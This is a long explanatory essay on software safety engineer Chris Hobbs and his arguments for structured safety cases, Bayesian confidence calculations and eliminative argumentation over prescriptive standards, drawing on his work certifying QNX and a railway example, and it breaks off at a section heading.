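# Chris Hobbs on Bayesian reasoning and structured safety cases

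## Who Chris Hobbs is and why he objects to prescriptive standards

A safety-critical system is one that can hurt people or damage the environment when it misbehaves. Aircraft controls and pacemakers are the familiar cases. The class now also takes in robot vacuum cleaners, which can fall down a staircase onto a child, and drinks machines that mix caffeine, a poison in large doses, into each cup. Software runs nearly all of them. Before such a product goes on sale, its maker usually has to persuade somebody outside the company that the software is fit for the job, and engineers disagree about what should count as persuasion. Some want the maker to follow a list of approved techniques. Others want a safety case: a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. (Engineers say "assurance case" when the argument also covers other properties, such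 as security.)

Chris Hobbs is a software safety engineer who favors safety cases over prescriptive standards. He trained as a mathematical philosopher but found few jobs in that field and became a programmer. Somebody first challenged him about the safety of his own software in the late 1980s. Around 2009 he joined QNX, which BlackBerry now owns. QNX makes an operating system, the software that shares out a computer's processor and memory, for use in cars, trains, medical devices and industrial machines. Hobbs worked on getting it certified until February 2024, when he left full-time employment to become a consultant and a visiting researcher at the University of Waterloo in Ontario. His textbook, *Embedded Software Development for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026), is in its third edition, and he edits the guidance of two working groups, one on assurance cases and one on the safety of complex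 systems. According to ETAPS (2025), a computer science conference where he gave a keynote, he is also a stakeholder member of the technical committee for UL 4600, a standard he recommends. He is a party to this dispute, and most of the stories below come from him.

### Safe enough

Hobbs (2015) began *When Are Software Systems Safe Enough?*, a lecture at Carleton University in Ottawa, with the claim that no system can be safe, only safe enough. He gave the reason seven years later, when the engineer Elecia White interviewed him for *Paint the Iceberg Yellow*, an episode of the podcast Embedded. He told her that building a safe product is trivially easy, because a train that never moves is safe, but that making the product useful introduces danger.

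Somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable, and the lecture described three common ways of doing it. Under the "as low as reasonably practicable" rule, society sets one level of risk that nobody may impose and another so low that nobody minds. Between them, the maker weighs the cost of each further reduction against its benefit, often by putting a price on a human life. A French rule, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), forbids a new system to carry more total risk than the equivalent system already in use. The third rule, minimum endogenous mortality, limits how much a new system may add to a country's existing rate of accidental death.

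These rules can lead to different conclusions about the same product. The French rule is of little use for a machine with no predecessor, and the mortality rule can give different answers in different countries. Some systems are safer if they give no answer than if they give a wrong one, while for others a rough answer is better than none. A maker who claims that a product is "safe enough" therefore has to explain what it is safe enough for, and by whose standard.

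### What a certificate demands

In many industries, an assessor from an independent certification body hears the explanation. (QNX has used TÜV Rheinland, a German body.) The assessor reads the developer's plans, analyses and test records, checks whether the engineers work the way their documents describe, and compares this with a published standard. If the assessor is satisfied, the body issues a certificate that the developer can show to customers. Hobbs cited a 2009 survey by Lloyd and Reeve of 16 companies' attempts at certification. Of those that had reached an outcome, a quarter had succeeded, and more than half the companies failed because they never finished the process.

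Many of the other standards are based on IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs, according to how rarely they must fail. QNX certified its operating system at SIL 3. For a function that runs continuously, SIL 3 means fewer than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours (a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour).

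Ten million hours is about 1,140 years. To be 95% confident from testing alone that a system averages no more than one dangerous failure in that time, an engineer would need about 30 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, assuming a constant failure rate. A thousand devices running continuously would take almost three and a half years to accumulate those hours, and a new software release would put the result in doubt.

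Records from customers are of limited help. QNX had kept careful figures on hours of use and reported failures before Hobbs arrived, but he told White that nobody knew what share of failures people reported. A driver whose car radio freezes turns it off and on again and never writes to the maker of the operating system. It is also unclear whether QNX should count one failure or a million if every such radio in the world stopped on the same day.

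For software, the committees behind the standards mostly asked for careful work instead of a measured failure rate. They reasoned that a bug is a fixed mistake and doesn't have a failure rate the way a worn bearing does. IEC 61508 lists techniques for designing, coding and checking software, and grades them by level as recommended, highly recommended or not recommended. Hobbs disagrees with the committees' reasoning. He thinks software fails randomly like anything else, because on a modern processor, where many tasks share the processor, whether a bug does any harm can depend on accidents of timing. Even if the committees are right about bugs, a developer can carry out every technique on the list without learning whether the product fails once in 10 million hours or once in 10 thousand.

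### The students in the locked room

A standard built this way is prescriptive. A goal-based standard requires the developer to demonstrate adequate safety but leaves the methods open. Hobbs's example of a goal-based standard is UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL published for autonomous vehicles and similar products. It gives the developer awkward situations to think about but doesn't prescribe a language or technique. The developer has to produce a safety case.

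His best-known complaint about prescription is a story from QNX. One of the standards highly recommended a technique, which Hobbs did not name to White, that the company's engineers considered useless. A developer may leave out a highly recommended technique, but must then justify the omission and show that its alternative is better. QNX did this for a number of years. Eventually the arguing became too awkward, so the company hired some students, "locked them in a room", as Hobbs put it, and had them carry out the technique. Hobbs called the exercise stupid, but it meant that QNX could say at the next certification that it had used the technique, and get its tick.

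If he was right about the technique, QNX spent money to make its certificate look stronger without changing its product. Outsiders cannot check his judgement without the name of the technique. The story is also awkward for Hobbs, because IEC 61508 and its relatives did not force QNX to use the technique. They let the company argue for leaving it out, which is roughly what a goal-based standard requires. QNX complied because arguing was more trouble, and under UL 4600 a developer has to argue for everything.

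Hobbs also objects that prescriptive standards are out of date. He estimates that a standard takes 10 to 15 years to arrive, so a list of mandatory techniques locks in practice that is at least a decade old. He added that some committee members did their own programming even earlier, when a processor had one core and ran one task to completion before starting the next.

He offered Markov models as an example. An engineer who builds one describes a system as a set of states, such as working, degraded and failed, and assigns each move from one state to another a probability that depends only on the present state. The engineer can then calculate, for instance, how much of the time the system will be available. Hobbs told White that he would not push the method, because present-day processors, which ship with 20 pages or more of known faults, do not behave predictably enough for it. Markov models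 already allow for randomness, so the stronger version of his argument is that the engineer must know the states and the probabilities must stay constant, and neither can safely be assumed on such hardware.

Hobbs said his book included a chapter on Markov models because the standards required it, and that the third edition might leave it out. The third edition still lists it as chapter 11, the first in the part on validating a design. A textbook for working engineers has to cover what assessors will ask about, but keeping the chapter also shows how much a standard's list of methods can influence a book, since Hobbs had said he would not push this one.

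In the same conversation, Hobbs said he expected a new edition of IEC 61508 that year, 2022, but it has still not appeared. The edition in force, IEC (2010), dates from April 2010. The catalogue entry for the software part of its replacement, IEC (2026), still lists the document as in development, with the final vote closing on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association, a British industry body, gives early 2027 as the likely publication date on its *Standards Development* page. That would make the gap between editions almost 17 years, longer than Hobbs estimated.

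Between editions, the committee issued supplementary specifications on software in 2016 and 2024. Nothing in the changes listed for the new edition suggests a move away from prescriptive requirements and towards goals. The committee lists new requirements for software tools and regression testing (repeating old tests after a change), and a new table of management activities. In the part on general requirements, IEC also lists more detailed requirements for staff competence and a clarification about artificial intelligence.

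### What goes into a safety case

In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, Hobbs (2019) uses an example about staff competence to show how an argument can remain doubtful even when its evidence is genuine. Suppose that a developer must show that its programmers are competent. It claims that all of them have completed training courses, and it produces genuine training records. But the teacher was presenting the material for the first time, the course concentrated on C although the team writes C++, and it took place two years ago. A box marked "training completed" would show that the programmers were trained, but not whether the training was any good.

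Engineers often draw a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which is defined in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). (The SCSC is the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional body, and BlackBerry QNX is among the standard's contributors.) A GSN diagram is a tree with the main claim, or goal, at the top and the narrower claims that support it below, sometimes with a note on the strategy that connects them. Each branch ends in a piece of evidence. In Hobbs's example, "the programmers are competent" sits above "all have completed training courses", and the training records are at the bottom. The diagram makes it easy to see which claims depend on which evidence, but for a long time the notation gave engineers little means of recording doubts about a step, such as whether the training records showed competence.

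A recorded doubt of this kind is called a defeater. Hobbs distinguishes three sorts. A rebutting doubt is about the claim itself, such as when a programmer on the team plainly cannot do the job. An undermining doubt is about the evidence, such as when somebody signed the attendance sheet for an absent colleague. An undercutting doubt is about whether the evidence, even if sound, supports the claim. Hobbs's worries about the teacher, the language and the date are all undercutting. Checklists handle this sort worst, because every document the assessor asks for is present and correct.

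A Bayesian belief network, or BBN, expresses the same doubt as probabilities. It is a graph of uncertain statements, in which the probability of one depends on the probabilities of others. The engineer would add a statement such as "the course was relevant", estimate how likely it is to be true, and estimate how likely the programmers are to be competent if the course was relevant and if it was not. A program then calculates how much confidence the top claim deserves. If an auditor later finds that the course covered the wrong language, the engineer changes one figure and recalculates the rest. GSN's designers deliberately left out such figures, apparently because they regarded them as partly fictional. Hobbs has used both methods, and at QNX he changed his view of how much the network added.

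### The case for the checklist

Hobbs sees some value in prescriptive standards. As a consultant, he sometimes visits medical start-ups spun out of universities. The founders know the medicine, but students who have since left wrote the software three years earlier. He told White that for such a company, a standard like IEC 61508 is a good guideline for building a system, perhaps a little out of date but "certainly better than nothing". A company that has never done a hazard analysis will not produce a good one just because someone asks it for a compelling argument.

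He also concedes that goal-based assessment is harder for everybody. Neither the assessor nor the developer has a checklist to work from. This seems a more serious drawback than he allows. Assessors using the same table of techniques will probably reach similar verdicts, but they may well disagree about a long argument, and a developer who writes well then has an advantage over one who merely builds well. Under a prescriptive standard, a customer comparing two certified products also knows at least that both makers did the listed work. Other branches of engineering often specify quite closely which analyses a safety argument must contain. The two approaches can also be combined. British nuclear regulators set operators broad goals and require a safety case from them, and their assessment principles still call for compliance with appropriate standards where a safety system depends heavily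 on software.

A safety case can also be empty paperwork, since a company could lock students in a room to draw a GSN diagram. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the weaknesses of current practice as confirmation bias (looking only for evidence that supports what one already believes), assurance after the fact, and safety cases written as a paperwork exercise. Richard Hawkins works at the University of York and contributed to the GSN standard, so he is criticising his own field.

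Hawkins expects more from improving the process of writing the safety case than from new notations and tools, and Hobbs has come to much the same view. In *Driving the Development Process from the Safety Case*, Hobbs, Joyce and Diemert (2024) complain that developers often treat the safety case as a way to wrap up finished work, and want them to build it step by step while they can still change the design. In a companion paper, *The Safety Case as a Process Driver*, Hobbs (2024) describes a trial of the idea outside software, at a Canadian flight school where novices taxi, refuel and fly aircraft by themselves. The school wrote a safety case for its own procedures and then treated each incident report as a defeater, a reason to think that some claim in the argument was false.

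## The QNX operating system: from two parallel arguments to a search for doubts

In his first years at QNX, before he began collecting doubts, Hobbs looked for probabilities. To argue that the operating system failed rarely enough for SIL 3, he first needed to estimate how often it failed.

### A fault tree that works in both directions

Engineers often make such an estimate with a fault tree. They put the dangerous event at the top of a diagram and work down through the failures that could cause it, writing "and" where several failures have to coincide and "or" where any one of them is enough. With an operating system, it is hard to know which failures to include, because so many things inside it could go wrong. Hobbs thinks there are only three kinds, for Linux as much as for QNX. As he explained on Embedded, an operating system has to respond to events, such as a signal from a sensor.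 It can miss an event because it is overloaded, respond wrongly, or respond correctly but corrupt its own internal state, so that it will fail on the next event.

Hobbs (2010), in *Fault Tree Analysis with Bayesian Belief Networks for Safety-Critical Software*, applied a Bayesian version of the fault tree to the Neutrino microkernel, the small core of QNX's operating system. In a conventional tree, any cause below an "or" always produces the event above it. A Bayesian tree can give each link a probability instead, since a missed event may do no harm. Engineers call this a noisy "or". Here is how it works, with invented figures for one month of operation:

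| Problem | Chance that it occurs | Chance that it then makes the system fail | Chance that it occurred, if the system has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed event | 2% | 50% | 37% |
| Wrong response | 1% | 80% | 29% |
| Corrupted state | 5% | 20% | 39% |

The engineer can work upwards, from causes to effect. If the three problems are independent, the system survives the month only if none of them makes it fail. The chance of failure is therefore 1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.5)(1 − 0.01 × 0.8)(1 − 0.05 × 0.2), or about 2.8%.

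The engineer can also use the network to work back from a system failure to its possible causes. A missed event and a system failure occur in the same month with a probability of about 1.02%. Dividing this by the overall chance of failure, 2.77%, gives a 37% chance that a system that has failed also missed an event. (The last column adds up to more than 100% because two problems can occur in one month.) Corrupted state is the most likely cause, although it is the least harmful of the three problems when it happens. The engineer can also change an input to see how much it matters. For example, halving the chance of corrupted state would lower the overall chance of failure from 2.8% to 2.3%.

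The arithmetic is easy, but it needs inputs. Hobbs described searching the failure logs for them, to see how often each kind of failure occurred and whether it became rarer or more common with each release. Since drivers restart a frozen radio without telling anyone, the logs leave out an unknown share of failures. A short list of complaints can also mean that few customers have installed the release yet.

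In *Building Functional Safety into Complex Software Systems, Part II*, a QNX white paper from about 2011, Hobbs considered testing a system that must respond correctly 9,999 times out of 10,000. If it passes N randomly chosen tests without a failure, the confidence that it meets the target is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N, so 99.5% confidence requires about 53,000 tests. After any failure, the engineers have to correct the system and run a new set. The tests must also resemble how customers will use the product, which Hobbs considered the main problem. He concluded that no single method was sufficient. A Bayesian network appealed to him partly because it could combine hard evidence with soft evidence, such as an engineer's judgement.

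### One argument, written twice

QNX prepared a safety case for its operating system in 2010 and in every year from 2012 to 2016. Hobbs recounts that the company wrote each one twice, once in GSN for external auditors, who expected that format, and once as a BBN to convince QNX's own safety engineers. *The Application of Bayesian Belief Networks to Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs and Lloyd, 2012) describes the approach.

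Hobbs had three complaints about GSN. One was that it gave engineers few ways to express doubt. They could color a claim yellow to show that there was counter-evidence, but the notation had no rules for what should follow. Another was that it made all evidence look equally important. If a claim rested mainly on one set of test results, with two other documents in support, the diagram would still show three identical symbols.

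Finally, GSN had no numbers, which made it harder to tell how much the main claim depended on any one piece of evidence. Hobbs could see why the designers had left them out. An engineer who enters rough guesses such as "about 60%" and "about 75%" may get back a confidence of 78.73662772635%, which looks far more exact than the guesses it came from.

The BBN version allowed for doubts, weights and numbers. All six safety cases satisfied the auditors, and QNX received its certificates. From 2013 these covered the most demanding level of ISO 26262, a functional safety standard for road vehicles, as well as IEC 61508. The auditors' verdicts gave QNX no reason to change its method.

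### The trouble with looking for support

Hobbs had meanwhile begun to worry about confirmation bias, which affected both versions. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) cited research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of it. An engineer asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will usually find some.

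He demonstrates the problem with a game. He shows people the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and asks them to work out the rule behind the sequence. They may propose more numbers, and he tells them whether those fit. People typically try 12, 14 and 16, which fit, and say the rule is "even numbers". He tells them it isn't. They try 18, 20 and 22, which also fit, and guess "add two", which is wrong too. With some customers, the numbers have reached the forties before somebody says 137, to be awkward, and learns that it also fits. The rule is only that each number must be larger than the one before.

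Every number the players tried fit both their own rule and the real one, so the answers could not help them choose between the two. They needed to try a number that their own rule excluded. Engineers writing a safety case are in a worse position, because nobody can tell them the answer. If they look for a counterexample and don't find one, there may be none, or they may have looked in the wrong place.

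As a warning, Hobbs cites the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". He believed that a properly prepared safety case would have saved the aircraft. Hawkins takes the review as support for safety cases, provided that engineers do them well, but it also shows that a company can have a safety case without being any safer.

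Some specialists doubt that confirmation bias has much effect here. Ladkin (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, cited a study in which the bias played no role in people's ability to detect logical fallacies. But this finding concerns people who read arguments. Even a careful reader who can tell when a conclusion doesn't follow from the stated facts has little chance of noticing a fact that the writer never looked for. Most of Hobbs's examples from QNX involve such missing facts.

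### Asking engineers what goes wrong

For the 2018 certification of the same operating system, QNX kept GSN but changed how its engineers used it. The company adopted eliminative argumentation, a method that John Goodenough, Chuck Weinstock and Ari Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and originally called eliminative induction.

The engineer still breaks the main claim into narrower ones, but at each step she also writes down every reason she can think of why the claim might be wrong (rebutting doubts), why the evidence might be wrong (undermining doubts), or why sound evidence might fail to support the claim (undercutting doubts). Her team then tries to remove each doubt, either by finding evidence against it or by changing the product or the way they work. They can also raise doubts about the new evidence. Confidence in the claim grows as the team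 removes doubts, and the auditor can see any that remain. This method makes use of confirmation bias, since someone whose task is to show that the system is unsafe will look hard for evidence of danger.

Hobbs also insists on agreeing on the argument before anybody collects evidence. He shows its structure to the product's stakeholders and asks whether it would convince them if he had the evidence. Typically they want something more, and he adds it. One of the claims he showed White was that a plan existed for tracing new risks once customers were using the product. A checklist would require only the plan, but Hobbs wanted to know whether anybody had used or approved it and whether the engineers knew about it.

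QNX reversed its questions to programmers in the same way. In earlier years, the people preparing the safety case asked whether a process was being followed, and the programmers said it was. In 2018 they asked whether the programmers could think of any occasion when it wasn't.

QNX required every programmer who submitted a code change for review to publish the results of static analysis, an automatic check of the code that does not involve running it. If the tool produced a new warning, the programmer had to justify it and get an additional approval. An audit of randomly chosen reviews had found no problems. But reviewers often sent code back for changes, sometimes several times, and the programmers did not always publish new results with the revised version. Several programmers had been uneasy about this for some time. Hobbs believes they would have reported a serious safety problem, but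 this had seemed too small to report, and nobody had asked them about it.

Another doubt concerned the document in which QNX tells customers about bugs that might affect safety and how to work around them. The engineers supposed, for the sake of argument, that it was incomplete, inaccurate or late. They could not rule out that it was late, and when they investigated, they found that QNX had not always sent it out on its regular cycle. The company now measures how promptly it sends the document and reviews the figure every quarter.

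The engineers also doubted the company's fault injection testing, in which they deliberately introduce errors into the operating system to see how it responds. They asked whether they did this often enough, whether they targeted the most important data, and whether the artificial errors resembled the random ones that occur in real use. They had to concede that the resemblance was imperfect, and QNX set about improving it. Hobbs had raised a similar doubt in the white paper some seven years earlier, calling realism the main difficulty with fault injection, though he was discussing a slightly different use of the technique, to estimate how many bugs remain. Someone at QNX had therefore been aware of the general problem throughout the years of paired safety cases, but it apparently took the 2018 exercise to get the company to work on it.

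QNX found more than twenty problems that its earlier safety cases had missed; Hobbs told White there were "25 or so". Some were technical and others procedural. The company fixed the trivial ones immediately and sent TÜV Rheinland thirteen concession requests for those that would take longer. In a concession request, a company admits that it does not fully comply with a particular paragraph of the standard and explains how it plans to do so. Hobbs remarks that the method may not suit somebody who is trying to get an inadequate product certified.

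QNX then stopped preparing a separate BBN version, which saved a good deal of work. Eliminative argumentation dealt with only one of Hobbs's complaints about GSN. Engineers could now record doubts, but they still could not give one piece of evidence more weight than another or put a number on their confidence. Hobbs wrote in 2019 that QNX was still exploring whether it could add both abilities.

### How far to trust the result

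This is a before-and-after comparison at one company, reported by someone who had helped introduce the method. QNX did not also prepare a 2018 safety case in the old way to see what it would have found. Two years had passed since the previous safety case, so some of the problems may have been new, although the programmers' worries about static analysis were not. The team had also prepared six earlier safety cases and may have got better at the job.

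It is also unclear which part of the change helped to find the problems. Somebody found the static analysis problem by asking programmers a better question, which a manager can do without a diagram or a theory of argument. Hobbs concedes that ordinary audits could have found every example he describes. Some of the more than twenty problems may also not have been dangerous. Hobbs says the missing static analysis results might not matter much, and he does not estimate how many of the other problems could have led to an injury.

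The comparison with the Bayesian networks is more persuasive. An engineer could use a network to express doubt as a number, and QNX had built one for each of the six earlier safety cases, but the networks did not reveal these problems either. A network calculates the consequences of the doubts that people put into it. If nobody considers that programmers might skip the check on revised code, no node represents that possibility, and the final probability will be too high even if the arithmetic is correct. Hobbs had promoted the networks himself, so he was also reporting a weakness in his own earlier work, which makes the account more credible.

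In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) reviewed research from the rest of the field and judged the evidence for the value of safety cases to be weak there too. The main study of whether they work relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners, reports on successful big projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes", and control studies were lacking. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins did not conclude that safety cases are useless, and they pointed out that most other safety activities have no better support. But a safety case costs money that a company could spend on something else, such as meeting a detailed standard for its own industry, so they wanted to know whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and under what conditions.

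One obstacle they mention is that managers are unlikely to pay for the same assurance work twice. QNX did pay to have the argument written twice for each of six safety cases. Hobbs doesn't report any record of which problems each version revealed, though such a record would have given the company unusually good data on two competing notations.

Habli and colleagues also ask for explanations of how a safety case changes what people do, because researchers can test these more easily than a claim about rare accidents. Hobbs offers one such explanation, which is that programmers keep minor worries to themselves until somebody asks for exceptions. A company could easily test this by asking half its programmers, chosen at random, whether they follow a process, and asking the other half when they last saw somebody depart from it. If both groups reported the same problems, the reversed question would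 deserve less credit for revealing them.

The method Hawkins proposed in 2025 is close to what QNX did in 2018. He wants developers to challenge their own argument each time they add a level to it, instead of waiting for a reviewer to do it at the end. His example is an insulin pump with three known hazards: too little blood sugar, too much, and infection. The developers then notice from experience with earlier pumps that some patients are allergic to the materials, so their list of hazards is incomplete. They add the allergy to the list and a new claim to the argument. Because the argument depends on the list being complete, they also arrange for users to report any new hazards once the pump is in use.

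Hawkins adds a useful restriction: developers should concentrate on challenges that could seriously threaten the argument, because otherwise they could invent trivial doubts indefinitely. But he made up the pump to show how the method works. He and his colleagues had written in the 2021 paper that such an example has explanatory value but "no external validity", meaning that it cannot show how the method would perform elsewhere. Despite its weaknesses, the QNX account at least describes engineers working on a product they had to get certified.

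### Defects, early drafts and student pilots

QNX did not give up Bayesian networks altogether. Hobbs and Ahmed (2021), in *Using Bayesian Modelling to Predict Software Incidents*, described early results from the company's research on using them to predict defects in embedded software. Hobbs told White that the aim was to see whether a network could predict how many bugs would appear in the field, and that he and his colleague Waqar Ahmed had built on work by Norman Fenton and Martin Neil. Fenton, Neil and Marquez, in *Using Bayesian Networks to Predict Software Defects and Reliability*, explain that the approach lets engineers take account of causes in the development process and combine measurements with judgements, which traditional software metrics do poorly.

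This is a narrower job than judging a whole safety case, and an engineer can eventually compare the prediction with the bugs that customers report, even if those reports are incomplete. Hobbs and Ahmed were also concerned with dangers that arise when every part works as designed, and they considered traditional fault trees least effective for these. A prediction of coding errors would not help much with such dangers either, unless the network also allowed for mistakes in deciding what the software should do.

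Most of Hobbs's later work has been on when to look for doubts. QNX's engineers had raised theirs about a product that already had customers and several certificates. Hobbs and colleagues want developers to start while the design can still change, and report that they have seen benefits from this in the automotive, aerospace, energy, nuclear and rail industries. Early safety cases helped engineers to derive safety requirements, choose an architecture and decide where testing would be most useful. For instance, a doubt about whether a component can meet its deadline may lead to a different design at that stage, but to a concession request after release.

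Engineers can only record the doubts they think of, however early they start. At the Canadian flight school that used incident reports as defeaters, students supplied doubts that the staff might never have thought of in a meeting, though in each case something had to go wrong first. After each report, the staff worked out what to correct and updated the argument and the procedures. According to Hobbs, the school also used the safety case to generate a significant part of its safety management system, the procedures by which it manages risk from day to day.

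None of this gave Hobbs the numbers that GSN lacked, and he went back to looking for them. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) again attaches a level of confidence to each claim and link, and uses these levels to calculate how much confidence to place in the main claim.

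## A railway control system: putting numbers on confidence

The paper began when somebody found, after a safety case had already gone out, that a piece of test equipment was out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment, and those tests supported claims in many parts of the argument. The engineers needed to know whether the main claim still held. They could not tell from a tree diagram, which puts each piece of evidence on its own branch and does not connect tests that share an instrument.

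### How sound the evidence is, and how much it proves

Hobbs and colleagues separate two judgements that are easy to confuse. The first, written x in the formulas, is how sure the engineers are that a piece of evidence is sound. The second, the link strength v, is how strongly the evidence would support the claim if it were sound.

The example is a claim that a complex algorithm is correct. The team has tested the algorithm and is 90% confident that it ran the tests and recorded the results properly. But no finite set of tests is likely to cover every state the algorithm can reach, so the tests have a link strength of only 17%. The team also has a formal mathematical proof that the algorithm is correct. A valid proof would show that the claim is true, so its link strength is 100%, but no expert has finished checking it, and the team is only 50% confident that it is valid.

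Either piece of evidence would support the claim without the other, so the engineers combine them with a Noisy-OR, the same device that Hobbs used in his fault tree:

P = 1 − (1 − k) × (1 − x₁v₁) × (1 − x₂v₂) × …

Here each product xv is the chance that one piece of evidence establishes the claim. The new term, k, is the Noisy-OR's "leakage", the confidence the engineers would have in the claim without any of the listed evidence, perhaps because a similar algorithm has worked well for years.

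With k set to zero, their inputs give these results (the arithmetic is not theirs):

| What the team does next | Tests, x | Proof, x | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 50% | 58% |
| Makes the tests perfect | 100% | 50% | 59% |
| Has the proof checked | 90% | 90% | 92% |

Engineers call this kind of comparison a sensitivity analysis. More work on the tests would be almost wasted, and the proof needs a reviewer.

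Some claims need all of their supports. A team can say that it has dealt with a system's hazards only if it has identified all of them and mitigated each one. For these claims the engineers use a Noisy-AND:

P = (1 − k) × (1 − (1 − x₁)v₁) × (1 − (1 − x₂)v₂) × …

Here v measures how much confidence in the claim falls if a support is false. At 100%, one false support reduces confidence to zero, while at 40% it reduces confidence by two-fifths. The leakage now counts against the claim, as the doubt that would remain even if every support were certain. Hobbs and colleagues set it to 0.1 for the hazards, which caps confidence at 90%.

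Hobbs and Lloyd had already proposed both functions in 2012. Their example was a safety manual, which tells customers how to build a product safely around somebody else's component. One claim was that the manual gave those customers the information they needed. Hobbs and Lloyd were certain that it defined a safe state for the system to fall back on, 80% sure that it defined the product's scope, and 80% sure that it defined the constraints on development. Their table of probabilities matches a Noisy-AND with no leakage and link strengths of 80%, 40% and 60%. Confidence in the claim is therefore 1 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.4) × (1 − 0.2 × 0.6), or 81%.

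QNX kept the network and the GSN diagram as separate documents until 2018. The newer method puts the numbers on the diagram itself.

### Jane Green's approvals

A train that never moves is safe, as Hobbs told White, but only if no other train is using the line. The imaginary system in the 2025 paper has to allow for this. A laser sensor pointing at the ground measures the train's speed, satellite navigation gives its position, and a beacon on the track transmits the train's movement authority, which is permission to travel as far as a certain point. A computer combines this information with the gradient and curvature of the track ahead, advises the driver, and applies power or brakes when appropriate.

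An independent monitor reads the same sensors and makes a much rougher calculation. If the main computer issues a dangerous command, the monitor stops the train. But another train that overran its own authority could then hit the stationary one. The safety case therefore has to include arguments that the monitor will stop the train when it should and that the main computer is reliable enough to make such stops rare.

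The argument has 58 claims, 5 strategies and 42 pieces of evidence. Hobbs and colleagues took its top level from an existing framework for autonomous vehicles, to avoid designing an argument to suit their experiment. They then annotated the evidence with details that a safety case normally leaves out: who produced each document, who approved it and when, how many pages it had, and which equipment the engineers used. A program searched the annotations for suspicious patterns, such as documents that nobody had approved, or a reviewer who approved many documents in a short time. In their extreme example, Bert Jones approves ten of Jill Brown's reports between 16:50 and 17:00 on a Friday.

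In a less blatant case, the program flagged Jane Green's approval of a 29-page verification report as too fast, because it came 2 hours and 52 minutes after a colleague submitted the report. The program then searched for her other approvals, lowered the confidence attached to them and recalculated. Confidence in the top-level claim fell by 67.68%, because she had approved almost all the verification reports.

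Jane Green may have done nothing wrong, since she had about six minutes for each page. But the project depended heavily on her care, and its managers could have asked a second engineer to check her work before issuing the safety case. They could have discovered this dependence without the calculation, by counting the names on the reports. The calculation is more useful for comparing several shared causes, because an instrument the team used in thirty minor tests may matter less than one it used in two important ones.

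Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the example is artificial. They wrote the paper to support a tutorial, according to the Safety-Critical Systems eJournal's *Foreword to the 2025 Autumn Issue*, published in January 2026. They do not report planting known faults in the argument to see how many the program would catch. Entering the annotations by hand was tedious, though a company could take most of them from the system that stores its documents. The list of possible annotations could also keep growing, since a supplier's suppliers can make mistakes too. A reviewer who knows about the program can fool it by leaving a report unread for two days and then approving it.

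The safety case was also small. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, list six published arguments that average 370 nodes, compared with 105 here. They estimate that Hobbs and Lloyd's method would take about 14 hours for an argument of roughly average size, if software supplied default values for four steps out of five. This estimate uses guessed timings of five minutes to assess each piece of evidence and 30 seconds for every other decision. (Simon Diemert works for Critical Systems Labs, which makes the software that Hobbs and colleagues used for their diagram.) Even if the work took five times as long, a company could justify spending two weeks on a product that might kill people, and would have more reason to worry about whether 30-second judgements are reliable.

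### Testing Hobbs's reply

Experts are often bad at this kind of estimate. In *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, Graydon describes an exercise in which twelve experts estimated how likely a system was to fail, compared their reasoning and revised their answers. Three had such strong doubts that they gave it a very high failure rate. The average estimates of the other nine still appeared to differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

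Many people who write safety cases dislike the numbers for this reason. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 of them. Thirteen had a negative opinion of quantitative methods and one had a positive one. Only two had used such a method on a real system. Some argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because outsiders are used to trusting figures from engineers. Another imagined telling a regulator that the team was 86% confident and then having to prove it.

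Hobbs and colleagues reply that their confidence levels are only starting points, which the engineer then varies, and that they compare ratios and ignore absolute values. This is a good answer for deciding what to work on next, because an engineer can be badly wrong about an input and still choose the right job. In the algorithm example, the team gave the tests a link strength of 17%, but checking the proof would still have helped more than perfecting the tests at any strength up to about 97%.

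The ratios are less robust. Suppose that a claim needs five of Jane Green's reports, and the program lowers confidence in each from 90% to 80%. If every link strength is 100%, confidence in the claim falls by 45% of its original value. With link strengths of 50% it falls by 24%, and with 20% by only 10%. All three link strengths are guesses that an engineer might defend. The figure of 67.68% also depends on how much the program marked down each approval, which the paper does not state. Giving it to two decimal places is the kind of false precision that Hobbs has warned about for years. The calculation supports little more than the conclusion that doubts about Jane Green would seriously damage confidence.

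The formulas also treat pieces of evidence as independent. Suppose that a team runs two tests, either of which would establish a claim, and is 90% confident in each. A Noisy-OR gives 99%. But if the only thing that could spoil either test is a faulty meter that both use, they will succeed or fail together, and the right answer is 90%. When a claim needs both tests, a Noisy-AND gives 81%, which is too low because the right answer is still 90%. The annotations let an engineer see what would happen if the meter were faulty, but they do not correct the figure she started from.

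A single percentage also doesn't show what kind of doubt the engineer has. The formal proof scores 50% because nobody has finished checking it, but it might also score 50% if a hundred reviewers had checked it and split evenly. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, distinguish these cases by recording belief, disbelief and uncertainty as three numbers that add up to one. Under their usual settings, the unchecked proof would have 100% uncertainty, while the disputed one would have about 49% belief, 49% disbelief and 2% uncertainty. The method also has different rules for combining independent and dependent evidence. But the engineer has to supply more numbers, and somebody still has to decide whether two tests are independent.

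### Counterexamples from NASA

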